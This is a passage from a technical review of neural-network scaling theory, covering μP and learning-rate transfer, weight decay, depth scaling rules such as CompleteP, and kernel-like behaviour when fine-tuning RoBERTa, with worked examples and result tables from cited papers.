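Overall, the μP model did about as well on the tests as the original model twice its size, though not on every test. The comparison is confounded because the retrained 6.7B model mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the μP model used higher numerical precision to avoid divergence. The evidence for learning-rate transfer is stronger, since the best learning rate also stayed stable in smaller, controlled experiments. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, don't transfer in the same way.

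### Which models use μP

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* that many language models with published training recipes, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A, use variants of μP.

For other commercial models, there are only hints. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, which OpenAI staff co-wrote. Kosson and colleagues infer that some of these models probably used similar scaling. The Grok-2 files are more direct evidence than the GPT-4 citation, since a report can cite a method that the model's developers didn't use.

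Knowing whether a model was trained with μP isn't enough to tell whether it learned features or trained lazily, because at any one width, suitable constants can make μP and the standard parametrisation identical. The regime of a particular run has to be measured.

μP also isn't always the best way to choose a learning rate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared it with a formula fitted to smaller runs, which gives one learning rate for the whole model. They used mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only some of their weights for each token, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and trained them on 500 billion tokens. The fitted learning rate gave better results at both sizes. After a final phase on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 42.2%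 for μP.

In these models, the logits and attention scores did not blow up with width under the standard parametrisation. Zhou and colleagues credit design changes such as QK-norm, which normalises the vectors that attention compares. When they left this step out of the calculation, the attention scores grew with width. This supports their explanation for the attention scores, but not for the output logits, which QK-norm doesn't normalise directly. They used the same initial weight size, 0.02, at every width instead of one proportional to 1/√n, so their result doesn't directly contradict the theory of Haas and colleagues.

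### Models of different widths learn similar features

Learning-rate transfer shows that wide and narrow models train best at similar learning rates, but they could still learn different things. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, compared what networks of different widths learn under μP. They tracked the loss, the predictions on individual test examples, the inner products of hidden activations for different inputs, and the attention patterns. In their main experiments, the networks trained on each example only once or a few times.

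All these quantities became more alike as the networks got wider. The width needed for nearly identical loss curves depended on the task.

| Training data | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, synthetic images like CIFAR-10 | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, photographs | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | one pass | about 4,000 |

Many language models have widths of 4,000 or more, so these results suggest that the infinite-width limit of μP can describe practical models, at least early in training. Training changed the distribution of the hidden activations, so the agreement across widths isn't a sign of kernel behaviour. Networks of different widths ended up with similar new distributions, but the researchers did not find the same consistency under the NTK parametrisation.

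Vyas and colleagues couldn't train an infinitely wide network, so they checked how closely the widest networks agreed with each other instead. On ImageNet and language, narrower networks gradually fell behind wider ones during training, and wider networks agreed with each other for longer. Averaging the predictions of several narrow networks removed the differences due to random initialisation, but the average still did worse than one wide network, so narrow networks also have a systematic disadvantage.

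This disadvantage is larger than a small correction to the infinite-width limit, which should shrink as 1/n. After long training, the excess loss instead followed power laws in width whose exponents differed from 1 and depended on the task. Wikitext-103 contains only about 100 million words, whereas developers now train language models on trillions of tokens. The consistency also concerns models of increasing width trained for a fixed time, while developers usually train larger models for longer. It is therefore an open question whether the limit still describes a model at the end of a long pretraining run.

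### Weight decay keeps the changes steady

μP is supposed to make a layer's activations change at the same rate at any width. Kosson and colleagues measured whether this happens in LLaMA models, an open transformer design from Meta, with up to about 1 billion parameters and a width of 2,048. They trained these models with AdamW on 20 billion tokens.

Let a layer compute Y = WX, where X contains its inputs for a batch of tokens. One update ΔW changes the output by ΔY = ΔW·X. The relative representation change is then

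‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (α_ΔW/α_W) · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The update alignment α_ΔW = ‖ΔW·X‖/(‖ΔW‖‖X‖) measures how well the update lines up with the inputs, and α_W is the same quantity for the weights W. The change ΔW·X includes only the effect of the layer's own update, not changes passed on from earlier layers.

The weights are random at initialization, so α_W is about 1/√n. μP assumes that α_ΔW doesn't depend on width, so the ratio α_ΔW/α_W should grow as √n. In a model 16 times wider, the ratio should be four times larger, and the relative weight update ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ should be four times smaller to compensate.

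Kosson and colleagues found that this holds only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide models. From then on, the relative weight update has to be the same at every width to keep the representation change steady.

Weight decay can achieve this. In the usual version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The weights eventually settle at a size where this shrinkage balances the growth from gradient updates, and the relative update is then proportional to √(ηλ). The table shows how a model that is 16 times wider compares with the original under μP.

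| Weight decay | Learning rate η | Coefficient λ | Relative weight update late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/16 | unchanged | 1/4 |
| Independent | 1/16 | 16 times larger | unchanged |

Standard weight decay gives the relative updates that μP prescribes, but learning rates transferred poorly with it. Independent weight decay, which keeps the product ηλ constant, overrides these updates. Learning rates transferred well with it, and the relative representation change stayed nearly the same at different widths. This is strong evidence that weight decay, rather than μP, keeps this change steady across widths during most of a run with AdamW.

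μP still helps at the beginning, when its lower learning rate makes the first updates smaller. As the weights approach their final size, this difference gradually disappears. The effect resembles learning-rate warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. Kosson and colleagues could largely reproduce the benefit without μP by adding an exponential warmup, although μP was slightly more stable at high learning rates. A linear warmup did not work as well, even when it lasted for half of training.

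The models used μP's learning rates but kept the standard initial readout weights, so the results concern the scaling of updates, not every part of μP. The measurements were also of changes from one step to the next, which could partly cancel out over time. But if the models had been approaching the kernel regime, the change per step should have shrunk as they got wider, and with independent weight decay it did not.

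### Two measures of update alignment

In 2024, Katie Everett and colleagues suggested that standard models tolerate large learning rates because updates and activations don't stay as well aligned as the theory assumes. Haas and colleagues reject this explanation. Over about 2,000 batches of transformer training, they found that update alignment decreased but hardly depended on width. But Kosson and colleagues found that alignment came to depend on width after the start of training.

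Kosson and colleagues attribute the change to batch size. Each token's own contribution to an update lines up perfectly with its activations, but the update also contains contributions from all the other tokens in the batch. If these other contributions are unrelated, they add up to about √(B/n) times the token's own contribution, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the width. Their batches contained about a million tokens, so at a width of 2,048 this factor is about 23. Early in training, the contributions are correlated and reinforce each other, but this correlation weakens over time. The infinite-width theory keeps B fixed while n grows, so it does not cover the case where B is much larger than n.

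The two groups also define the size of an update differently. Both divide the change an update causes by the size of the update and the size of the input. Kosson and colleagues measure the update's size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Haas and colleagues use the operator norm, the largest factor by which the update can stretch any input.

For example, two Adam updates to a square matrix of width 4,096 might each move every weight by 1/4,096. In the first, the signs are coordinated so that all the changes reinforce each other for one particular input. In the second, the signs are random. The two measures below are for the input that each update stretches most.

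| Update | Stretch | Alignment, operator norm | Alignment, Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated signs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random signs | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

The operator-norm measure is 1 in both cases, although the second update has only about a thirtieth of the effect. The Frobenius-norm measure captures this difference, which grows with width. Both groups' findings can therefore be correct if updates in wider models still act strongly on the activations but spread over more directions.

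The Frobenius norm is more useful than the operator norm for choosing Adam's learning rate, because Adam controls the size of individual weight changes rather than the operator norm of the whole update. Haas and colleagues object that measures based on the Frobenius norm do not distinguish a loss of alignment from an increase in the number of directions in the update. The objection is fair if the question is whether updates still align with the activations, but both effects reduce how much a given learning rate changes the activations.

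The measurements also covered different periods. Haas and colleagues added up all the updates since initialisation over about 2,000 batches, while Kosson and colleagues measured individual updates in runs of about 19,000 steps. Comparing both measures on the same runs would settle more of the dispute.

Kosson and colleagues' result could also explain why Haas and colleagues' best learning rate for AdamW fell as 1/√n. If the alignment ratio doesn't depend on width, the relative weight update should stay constant as width grows, which also requires a learning rate proportional to 1/√n early in training. The experiment without trainable layer normalisation supports Haas and colleagues' explanation, but the exponent alone is consistent with both.

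A later result falls between the two positions. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that, in transformers that normalise their weights and activations, the learning rate transfers well across widths when the hidden-layer rate is proportional to n^(−3/4). For a model 16 times wider, this means dividing the rate by 8, compared with 16 under full alignment and 4 under no alignment. The paper's alignment measurements are consistent with the intermediate value, so the right exponent may depend on the architecture.

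### Does kernel behaviour begin at small widths?

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) that kernel behaviour may affect wide language models after all. They trained three- and four-layer fully connected networks on small sets of images, using Adam and cross-entropy, and measured the empirical NTK at the start of training and at the lowest test loss.

They measured the kernel's trace (its overall size) and its effective rank (roughly the number of directions along which the network learns). In narrow networks, the effective rank rose with width, which they interpret as a sign of feature learning. The effective rank levelled off, and the relative growth of the trace during training began to shrink, beyond a width of about 500 for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The feedforward layers of language models are much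 wider, for example 14,336 in Mistral-7B.

The transition is evidence that these networks move towards the kernel regime as they get wider, but not that they are in it just above the transition. In the four-layer networks, the relative growth of the trace fell roughly as n^(−0.7). At that rate, increasing the width from 500 to 14,336 would reduce the growth about tenfold. If the trace grew by 500% during training at width 500, it would still grow by about 50% at width 14,336, which is far too much for a fixed kernel. The trace also measures only the kernel's size, so the kernel could change direction without affecting the trace.

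Nikolaou and colleagues' setup favours kernel behaviour more than language-model pretraining does. They kept the training set small and fixed while they widened the networks, so a small change in each weight became enough to fit it. Language models train for much longer on far more data. The comparison of widths is also generous, because a transformer's feedforward layers are usually several times wider than the vector it carries for each token. Nikolaou and colleagues say their numbers don't carry over directly to transformers, and that data and other parts of the architecture could move the transition to larger widths.

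Vyas and colleagues' language experiments are evidence against a transition to kernel behaviour near width 1,000, since their transformers still learned features at widths of several thousand. But those transformers were trained under μP, which scales differently from the standard parametrisation, so the experiments don't rule out a transition at larger widths under the standard parametrisation.

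### Changes measured in language models

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a language model with its own starting point. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT models with 124 million parameters and a width of 768 on web text, using six optimisers. They measured the cosine similarity between initial and current weights, and between initial and current hidden activations on the same text. After 5,000 steps, both the weights and the activations had moved far from their starting values with every optimiser.

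Lazy training would have kept both similarities close to 1, so these runs were not lazy. The hidden activations are better evidence than the weights, because weight decay removes the initial weights over time even if the network learns nothing useful. But rotating the activations would also lower their cosine similarity. The runs used only one fairly small width, so they don't show how the change scales with width.

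Checkpoints from larger models show that some activations keep changing during training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracks unusually large activations in Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In early and late layers, these activations grew quickly during the first 60,000 steps and then declined. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) examines the large change that the last layer makes to each token's vector. In Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, this change kept growing as training continued. These patterns are hard to reconcile with nearly fixed activations, though neither paper compares the whole hidden state with its initial value.

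Measuring the tangent kernel takes much more computation, but *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) shows that it can be done for hidden states in pretrained Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, without storing the whole kernel. Repeating the measurement at successive checkpoints would directly show how the kernel changes during training.

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel throughout training, but in a transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of images and related data. On ten training examples, the kernel changed sharply in the first 50 of 800 epochs and was almost constant after about 200. Fort and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the kernel also settled only after training had changed it.

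Researchers have measured large changes in the hidden activations of language models, but a large change in the tangent kernel is inferred from those measurements. The inference is reasonable because Yang and Hu's theorem shows that, in very wide fully connected networks, the activations cannot change while the kernel stays fixed. The claim that the largest commercial models also learn features is an inference from smaller, open models.

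### Muon and other newer optimisers

Most of these results concern Adam, but developers increasingly use Muon. For each weight matrix, this optimiser averages recent gradients and sets all the non-zero singular values of that average, the factors by which it stretches different directions, to the same size. If the average is an n × n matrix with no zero singular values, the resulting update stretches every input by the same factor, so its Frobenius-norm alignment is exactly 1/√n for any input at any time in training. Kosson and colleagues suggest that this constant alignment could avoid many of the difficulties they found with AdamW.

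It also simplifies the correct learning-rate scaling. An update with a fixed stretch changes the activations by the same amount at any width, so the learning rate for a square matrix shouldn't depend on width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) confirms this in experiments. Learning rates transferred when they were proportional to √(d_out/d_in), where d_in and d_out are the matrix's numbers of inputs and outputs. They transferred poorly under a popular rule that raises them as √n to match the size of Adam's updates, and under a rule that lowers them as 1/n.

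Hyperparameter transfer with Muon isn't always exact. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that the best learning rate for GPT-2 models shifted noticeably with width, but this hardly mattered because the loss was similar over a range of learning rates. In *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), which combined Muon and AdamW under μP, hyperparameters transferred approximately across widths, and the loss was lower than with the standard parametrisation as the models got wider.

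Muon may also change which features a model learns. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that models pretrained with Muon were more robust to corrupted images and text than models pretrained with Adam, and that their hidden activations were more useful for new tasks. This is evidence of feature learning in the strong sense, meaning that the learned features are useful.

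Zhang and colleagues trained models with different optimisers, from the same initial weights and on the same data, and found that their hidden activations became increasingly dissimilar. Yet the gap between the models' losses was almost constant across batches of validation text, at about 0.07 between Adam and Muon. Two models can therefore have high or low loss on the same text while representing it differently, so similar patterns of loss are not evidence that they have learned the same features.

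## Language-model pretraining at increasing depth

A deep network can learn features as a whole even if each of its layers trains almost lazily. Theory predicts this for very deep transformers under one of the two leading rules for scaling depth. Researchers disagree about whether it matters at the depths used in practice.

### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives for a token, instead of replacing that vector. This is a residual connection, and the running total is the residual stream. With L layers (in this section L stands for depth, not the loss), the stream follows

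h_(l+1) = h_l + L^(−α) F_l(h_l).

Here F_l is a block, such as attention or a feedforward network, and α controls how much each block's output shrinks as the model gets deeper. The standard parametrisation and μP, which deals only with width, don't scale block outputs with depth, so α = 0 for both. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared these two parametrisations with rules that set α to 0.5 and 1.

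Without scaling, the stream grows with depth even before training. Dey and colleagues calculate this growth for ReLU blocks with one weight matrix each and no layer normalisation. With ordinary random weights, each block multiplies the stream's average squared activation by 1 + ½L^(−2α). Over 100 blocks (L = 100), the total growth is a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷ for α = 0, 1.65 for α = 0.5 and 1.005 for α = 1. Stability at any depth therefore requires α to be at least 0.5. At α = 1 the stream is very stable, but the random initial blocks hardly affect it.

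Training changes the blocks in a coordinated way, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling. For the residual stream to change by the same amount whatever the network's depth L, each block has to contribute about 1/L. The multiplier already scales each contribution by L^(−α), so the weights have to change by about L^(α−1). With Adam, the learning rate therefore has to be proportional to 1/√L for α = 0.5 and independent of depth for α = 1.

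### Why blocks become lazy at α = 0.5

Dey and colleagues explain the consequence with a block that multiplies its input by two matrices, F(h) = W₂W₁h. If training changes both matrices, the block's contribution to the stream changes by

L^(−α) [W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁] h.

The block's linearised model predicts the first two terms and omits the third, the product term. The linear terms have size 1/L, as required, and the product term has size L^(α−2), so the ratio of the product term to the linear terms scales as L^(α−1). This ratio shrinks as 1/√L at α = 0.5 and doesn't shrink at α = 1.

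For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers that start at 1, and every block receives an input of 1. Adding the direct contributions of all the blocks gives the following.

| Depth L | α | Change in each weight | Linear terms, total | Product terms, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Any | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

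The stream changes substantially in every row, but at α = 0.5 the linearised blocks account for almost all of the change in a deep network. The same argument applies to nonlinear blocks, including attention. In the Taylor expansion of such a block, the term of order k has size L^(−α)L^(k(α−1)), so every term after the first becomes negligible unless α = 1.

Linearisation of individual blocks doesn't make the whole network a kernel method. *Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had already described this linearisation and pointed out that changes in different blocks still multiply each other. In a network with 100 blocks, each of the 4,950 pairs of blocks contributes a product of about 1/100 × 1/100, and these add up to about half. The products within blocks are too few and too small to add up in this way. A late block also works with features that earlier blocks have learned,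 even if it is nearly linear in its own weights.

### Complete feature learning

Dey and colleagues turn this distinction into a requirement. They call a layer lazy with respect to some set of weights if updating only those weights changes the layer in almost the same way as it changes the linearised model:

|Δh − Δh_lin| / |Δh_lin| → 0 as width and depth grow.

The definition excludes cases where the layer is exactly linear in those weights at finite size, since no scaling rule could change that. A parametrisation has complete feature learning if neither the hidden layers nor the output is lazy with respect to any subset of the weights. Within the range from 0.5 to 1, only α = 1 satisfies this, so the paper's version of it is named CompleteP. CompleteP also includes rules for the learning rates of biases and layer normalisation, for weight decay, and for Adam's ε, a small constant that prevents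 division by zero.

The requirement is stricter than Yang and Hu's definition of feature learning, which α = 0.5 also satisfies. It also concerns the limit of infinite depth. Dey and colleagues tuned their models at two layers, and going from two layers to 128 at α = 0.5 makes the product term about eight times smaller relative to the linear terms, which is a large reduction but doesn't make the blocks linear.

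### Deeper models and compute

The first experiments trained transformers of width 256 on 300 million tokens, with between 2 and 128 layers. For comparison, the largest LLaMA model, with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers. The best learning rate and the best initial weight size shifted with depth under the standard parametrisation, under μP and at α = 0.5. Both stayed about the same at α = 1, which was also the only setup where deeper models consistently reached a lower loss with the settings tuned at two layers.

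Dey and colleagues then trained models with 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. The models became less sensitive to the learning rate, but α = 1 still gave the lowest loss. The table shows two model shapes with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings. Accuracy is averaged over several tests of common sense, knowledge and reading.

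| Shape | Measure | μP | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | Validation loss | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| | Compute saved relative to μP | – | −19.6% | 11.8% |
| | Accuracy | 54.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | Validation loss | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| | Compute saved relative to μP | – | −23.7% | 34.4% |
| | Accuracy | 52.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

The first shape was best for both μP and α = 1. The savings are estimates, because Dey and colleagues converted differences in loss into compute with a power law fitted to three model sizes, but the ranking doesn't depend on that conversion. The advantage of α = 1 persisted when they trained smaller models on 200 tokens per parameter.

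CompleteP (α = 1) makes narrow, deep models more practical. Developers often choose a width about 100 times the number of layers, a convention from experiments under the standard parametrisation. At the largest model size, CompleteP kept the loss within 1% of the best value down to a width-to-depth ratio of 11.8, compared with 38.7 for μP. Deep models respond more slowly, but they suit hardware with little memory that loads one layer at a time.

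### Did laziness cause the losses?

Dey and colleagues attribute μP's growing disadvantage to settings that no longer suit deeper models. The argument about vanishing product terms doesn't apply to μP, because μP leaves the blocks unscaled. The savings of 11.8% and 34.4% therefore don't measure how much laziness hurts training.

The comparison between α = 0.5 and α = 1 is more relevant, and α = 0.5 did worse at both shapes. But these runs also used settings tuned at two layers, and the best learning rate for α = 0.5 rises with depth, so part of the gap could come from a learning rate that was too low. Laziness might explain why the best rate rises, since larger updates would partly restore the product term. The experiments can't separate the two explanations.

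Dey and colleagues measured laziness directly only in a toy network of width 256 with two matrices per block and no nonlinear function. They took one gradient step on handwritten digits and compared the change with the linearised prediction. At α = 0.5 the relative difference fell as 1/√L, at α = 1 it did not vanish, and unscaled networks diverged at large depth. This confirms the calculation, but one step in a toy network is weak evidence about a trained transformer. They also describe the step as updating only the second matrix of one block, but the toy network is exactly linear in that matrix, so the difference should have been zero at every depth. Presumably the plotted results come from updating both matrices.

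Yang and colleagues have better evidence from trained networks, though these were image classifiers. They used two-layer blocks scaled by 1/√L and varied the learning rate and the block multiplier together. When they doubled the learning rate, keeping performance about the same required dividing the multiplier by four with two blocks, but only by two with 1,024 blocks. Doubling the weight changes in both layers quadruples their effect if the product of the changes dominates, but only doubles it if the linear terms dominate. The shift from four to two is therefore what one would expect if the blocks became linear in their weights as depth increased.

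Neither group tested this in a language model. The theory also keeps the number of training steps fixed as depth grows, whereas pretraining takes many steps. Over those steps, the weights can move far from their starting values, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' GPT models, and product terms can grow. A direct test, based on Yang and colleagues' theory, would be to replace every block with its linearised version and check whether the model performs equally well.

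### The case for α = 0.5

Yang and colleagues favour α = 0.5 because it gives more feature diversity, their term for how much nearby layers differ in what they compute. If two layers are a small fraction ε of the network's depth apart, their activations differ by about √ε at α = 0.5, because the blocks' random initial weights move the stream like a random walk. For larger α up to 1, the difference is only about ε. For layers 1% of the depth apart, these differences are about 0.1 and 0.01. When α is above 0.5, the blocks' random initial weights stop mattering as depth grows, and neighbouring layers receive nearly the same updates, which Yang and colleagues consider a waste of parameters.

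They argue that α = 0.5 is the best choice for blocks with a single weight matrix, which have no product term to lose. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with such blocks, the best learning rate stabilised from about 64 blocks onwards. At α = 1 it kept shifting, and the training loss was worse. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) also found that hyperparameters transferred well with 1/√L scaling, in convolutional networks with one convolution per block and in vision transformers. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) later proved, under certain technical conditions, that training in this regime has a well-defined infinite-depth limit with feature learning, again for one-layer blocks.

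Yang and colleagues argued that in blocks with several weight matrices, such as transformer blocks, no choice of multiplier and learning rates could keep both the product terms and feature diversity, and they did not claim that α = 0.5 was optimal for such blocks. In their transformer tests, which used about 4 billion tokens per run, the best learning rate was roughly independent of depth midway through training, but by the end it fell with depth as 1/√L. They concluded that 1/√L scaling might be useful in practice but was likely to be brittle.

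The two groups therefore agree on the mechanism but disagree about which loss matters more. Dey and colleagues give up diversity to keep each block nonlinear in its weights, and their language-model results suggest this is a good trade. Simon and colleagues describe the two limits as a stream that changes smoothly with depth and one that diffuses randomly, and they think it isn't yet clear which limit is more important to study.

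### Later tests

The strongest challenge to CompleteP came from Apple. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that learning rates transferred across depth at both α = 0.5 and α = 1. Their largest model had a slightly lower loss at α = 0.5, which they suggest could be a benefit of feature diversity. Their transformers used QK-norm, but removing it did not break transfer at α = 0.5. They also found that Dey and colleagues had derived the wrong rule for Adam's ε in the embedding layer, and that the published code applied the same ε to all weights. Dey and colleagues have since corrected both.

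Mlodozeniec and colleagues did not show that these errors caused the earlier failure at α = 0.5. But their result weakens the claim that only α = 1 allows transfer, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that laziness does much harm at the depths they tested.

*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* supports the opposite view. Its analysis allows 1/√L scaling for blocks with one matrix but requires 1/L for blocks with two or more, because of the product term. In its tests on GPT-2-style models, CompleteP-style scaling transferred well, while 1/√L scaling often became unstable or failed to transfer. The derivation assumes that every part of a weight update should contribute as much as stability allows, so it assumes the product term is important rather than proving it.

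Other experiments are less informative about the dispute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* found that α = 1 gave a lower loss than no depth scaling for models with 3 to 192 layers, but that comparison did not include α = 0.5. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), the best learning rate stayed about the same with several residual scalings, including no scaling. Learning-rate transfer can therefore depend on the optimiser, and a stable best learning rate is not by itself evidence that the layers are not lazy.

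The choice is simpler for looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly. *Loop-μP* (2026) shows that the repeated block's contributions point in similar directions even before training, because they come from the same weights. Their sum grows in proportion to the number of loops rather than its square root, so the multiplier has to shrink as one over the number of loops. With an exponent of 0.5, the residual stream would grow without limit as the number of loops increases.

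## Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, for example to classify film reviews. Pretraining changes a language model too much for the kernel at random initialisation to describe the result. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights θ_pre and often changes them only a little, so it could behave like a kernel method with a different kernel,

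K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_pre)·∇f(x′; θ_pre).

The kernel of a pretrained model already contains the features learned in pretraining. Two reviews that call a film dull in different words may have little in common under the kernel of a randomly initialized network, but their gradients can be similar under the pretrained kernel, so training on one also changes the output on the other. Kernels taken from partly trained image classifiers benefited from learned features in the same way.

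Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such a kernel describes the fine-tuning of language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that predicts missing words, on 14 classification tasks, mostly with 16 or 64 examples per class.

### Two conditions and a kernel for Adam

Malladi and colleagues' definition of kernel behaviour has two conditions:

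1. *Linearisation*: each training step changes the output by about as much as the first-order Taylor expansion predicts, f(x; θ_t) − f(x; θ_(t−1)) ≈ ∇f(x; θ_(t−1))·(θ_t − θ_(t−1)).
2. *Fixed features*: the gradients stay close to their pretrained values, ∇f(x; θ_t) ≈ ∇f(x; θ_pre).

Any smooth network meets the first condition if the steps are small enough. The second is more demanding because it implies that a single kernel can describe the whole run.

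For gradient descent, the two conditions lead to the function-space equation with a constant kernel. But developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam. Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam's updates depend on little more than the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves up or down by about η. A step on the example x′ then changes the output on x by

−η sign(ℓ′) ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)),

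where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on x′. The last product is the kernel for this sign-based version of Adam. It is asymmetric because only the training example determines the update.

Taking the signs of gradients can change which inputs count as similar. Suppose a model with two weights has gradients (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 3) on two inputs. The ordinary kernel is 0.6 between the inputs and 9.01 between each input and itself, so the inputs are nearly unrelated. The sign-based kernel is 3.1 in every case, so a step on either input changes both outputs equally.

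Malladi and colleagues also fine-tuned models using only the signs of the gradients, and the results were comparable to Adam's. However, their sign-based kernel describes only short training runs, and they cite concurrent work by Etai Littwin and Greg Yang, who found that no kernel can describe Adam training in general.

### Why a good prompt keeps the change small

To fine-tune a language model as a classifier, one usually replaces its readout with a new one. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the pretrained readout and turns the task into word prediction. To classify film reviews, for example, one adds "It was" and a blank to the end of each review, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as the missing word.

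Pretraining has already taught the model to fill blanks, so it may be nearly right on a prompted task before fine-tuning starts. Malladi and colleagues assume that wider models do better on the task without fine-tuning, and that an infinitely wide model would do it perfectly. Under this assumption, the derivative ℓ′ shrinks to zero as the width grows. They prove that prompt-based fine-tuning then meets both conditions for kernel behaviour in the infinite-width limit, even if the model learned features during pretraining.

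A two-weight model with output f = wu illustrates the argument. Both weights start at 1, and the learning rate is 1. If the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is ℓ′ = −e, one gradient step raises each weight by e and the output by 2e + e². The linearised model predicts a rise of 2e, without the e² term.

| Size of ℓ′ before the step | Linear terms | Product term | Product term relative to linear terms |
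|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.5% |

The gradients are the weights themselves, so they change by a fraction e. Pretraining resembles the first row, and fine-tuning a model that is already nearly right resembles the last row.

Sign-based updates move every weight by η regardless of the size of ℓ′, so a small error doesn't make the step smaller. The theorem therefore also assumes that the fine-tuning learning rate shrinks in proportion to the largest initial error. In practice, the best learning rate is lower for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

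The assumption about wider models has weaker support. Malladi and colleagues compared the average size of ℓ′ in RoBERTa-base, which has a width of 768, and RoBERTa-large, which has a width of 1,024. The average was lower in the larger model on four of nine tasks, the same on two and higher on three. The larger model is also deeper, so this isn't a clean test of width. But the values were not small. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.56, and an undecided model with two possible answers would have a value of 0.5. The theorem therefore offers a possible mechanism for the experimental results rather than an established explanation.

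### Results on the 14 tasks

The table shows accuracy on some of the tasks with 64 examples per class. Kernel regression uses the version of the sign-based kernel that takes signs on both sides, which is easier to fit because it is symmetric. The linearised model inserts the weights from ordinary fine-tuning into the Taylor expansion around the pretrained weights, with no separate training.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Kernel regression | Linearised model | Fine-tuned with Adam |
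|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 79.0% | 89.1% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 32.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% | 48.5% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 86.2% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 51.2% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 74.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 48.1% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 67.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 49.8% | 64.1% | 56.9% | 76.9% |

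On two-class film reviews and customer reviews, both approximations nearly match fine-tuning. On SNLI, fine-tuning improves accuracy by 27.1 points, while the linearised model improves it by only 7.1. Malladi and colleagues count 12 tasks on which the kernel does about as well as fine-tuning, eight of which also show kernel behaviour during training.

These counts depend on lenient, hand-picked thresholds. The linearised model had to recover at least half of the improvement, and the fixed-features condition allowed the kernel's entries to change by up to 200% on average. With 64 examples per class and gradient descent, the average change was 37% on one set of film reviews and 66% on SST-2, so the kernel was far from constant even on tasks that count as successes. Some of this change could be overall growth, which leaves the relative similarities between inputs unchanged, but the measure doesn't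 distinguish such growth from other changes.

The kernel did worst at classifying questions by the type of answer they require (TREC). With 16 examples per class and gradient descent, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%. The prompt for this task was only a blank and a colon before the question, which gives little indication of what to predict. Malladi and colleagues also blame the prompts for the kernel's poor results on MNLI and SNLI, where putting "Maybe" between the two sentences produces ungrammatical text.

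They tested the effect of the prompt directly on SST-2, with 16 examples per class and gradient descent.

| Setup | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| "It was" and a blank | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| A blank only | 88.1% | 78.3% |
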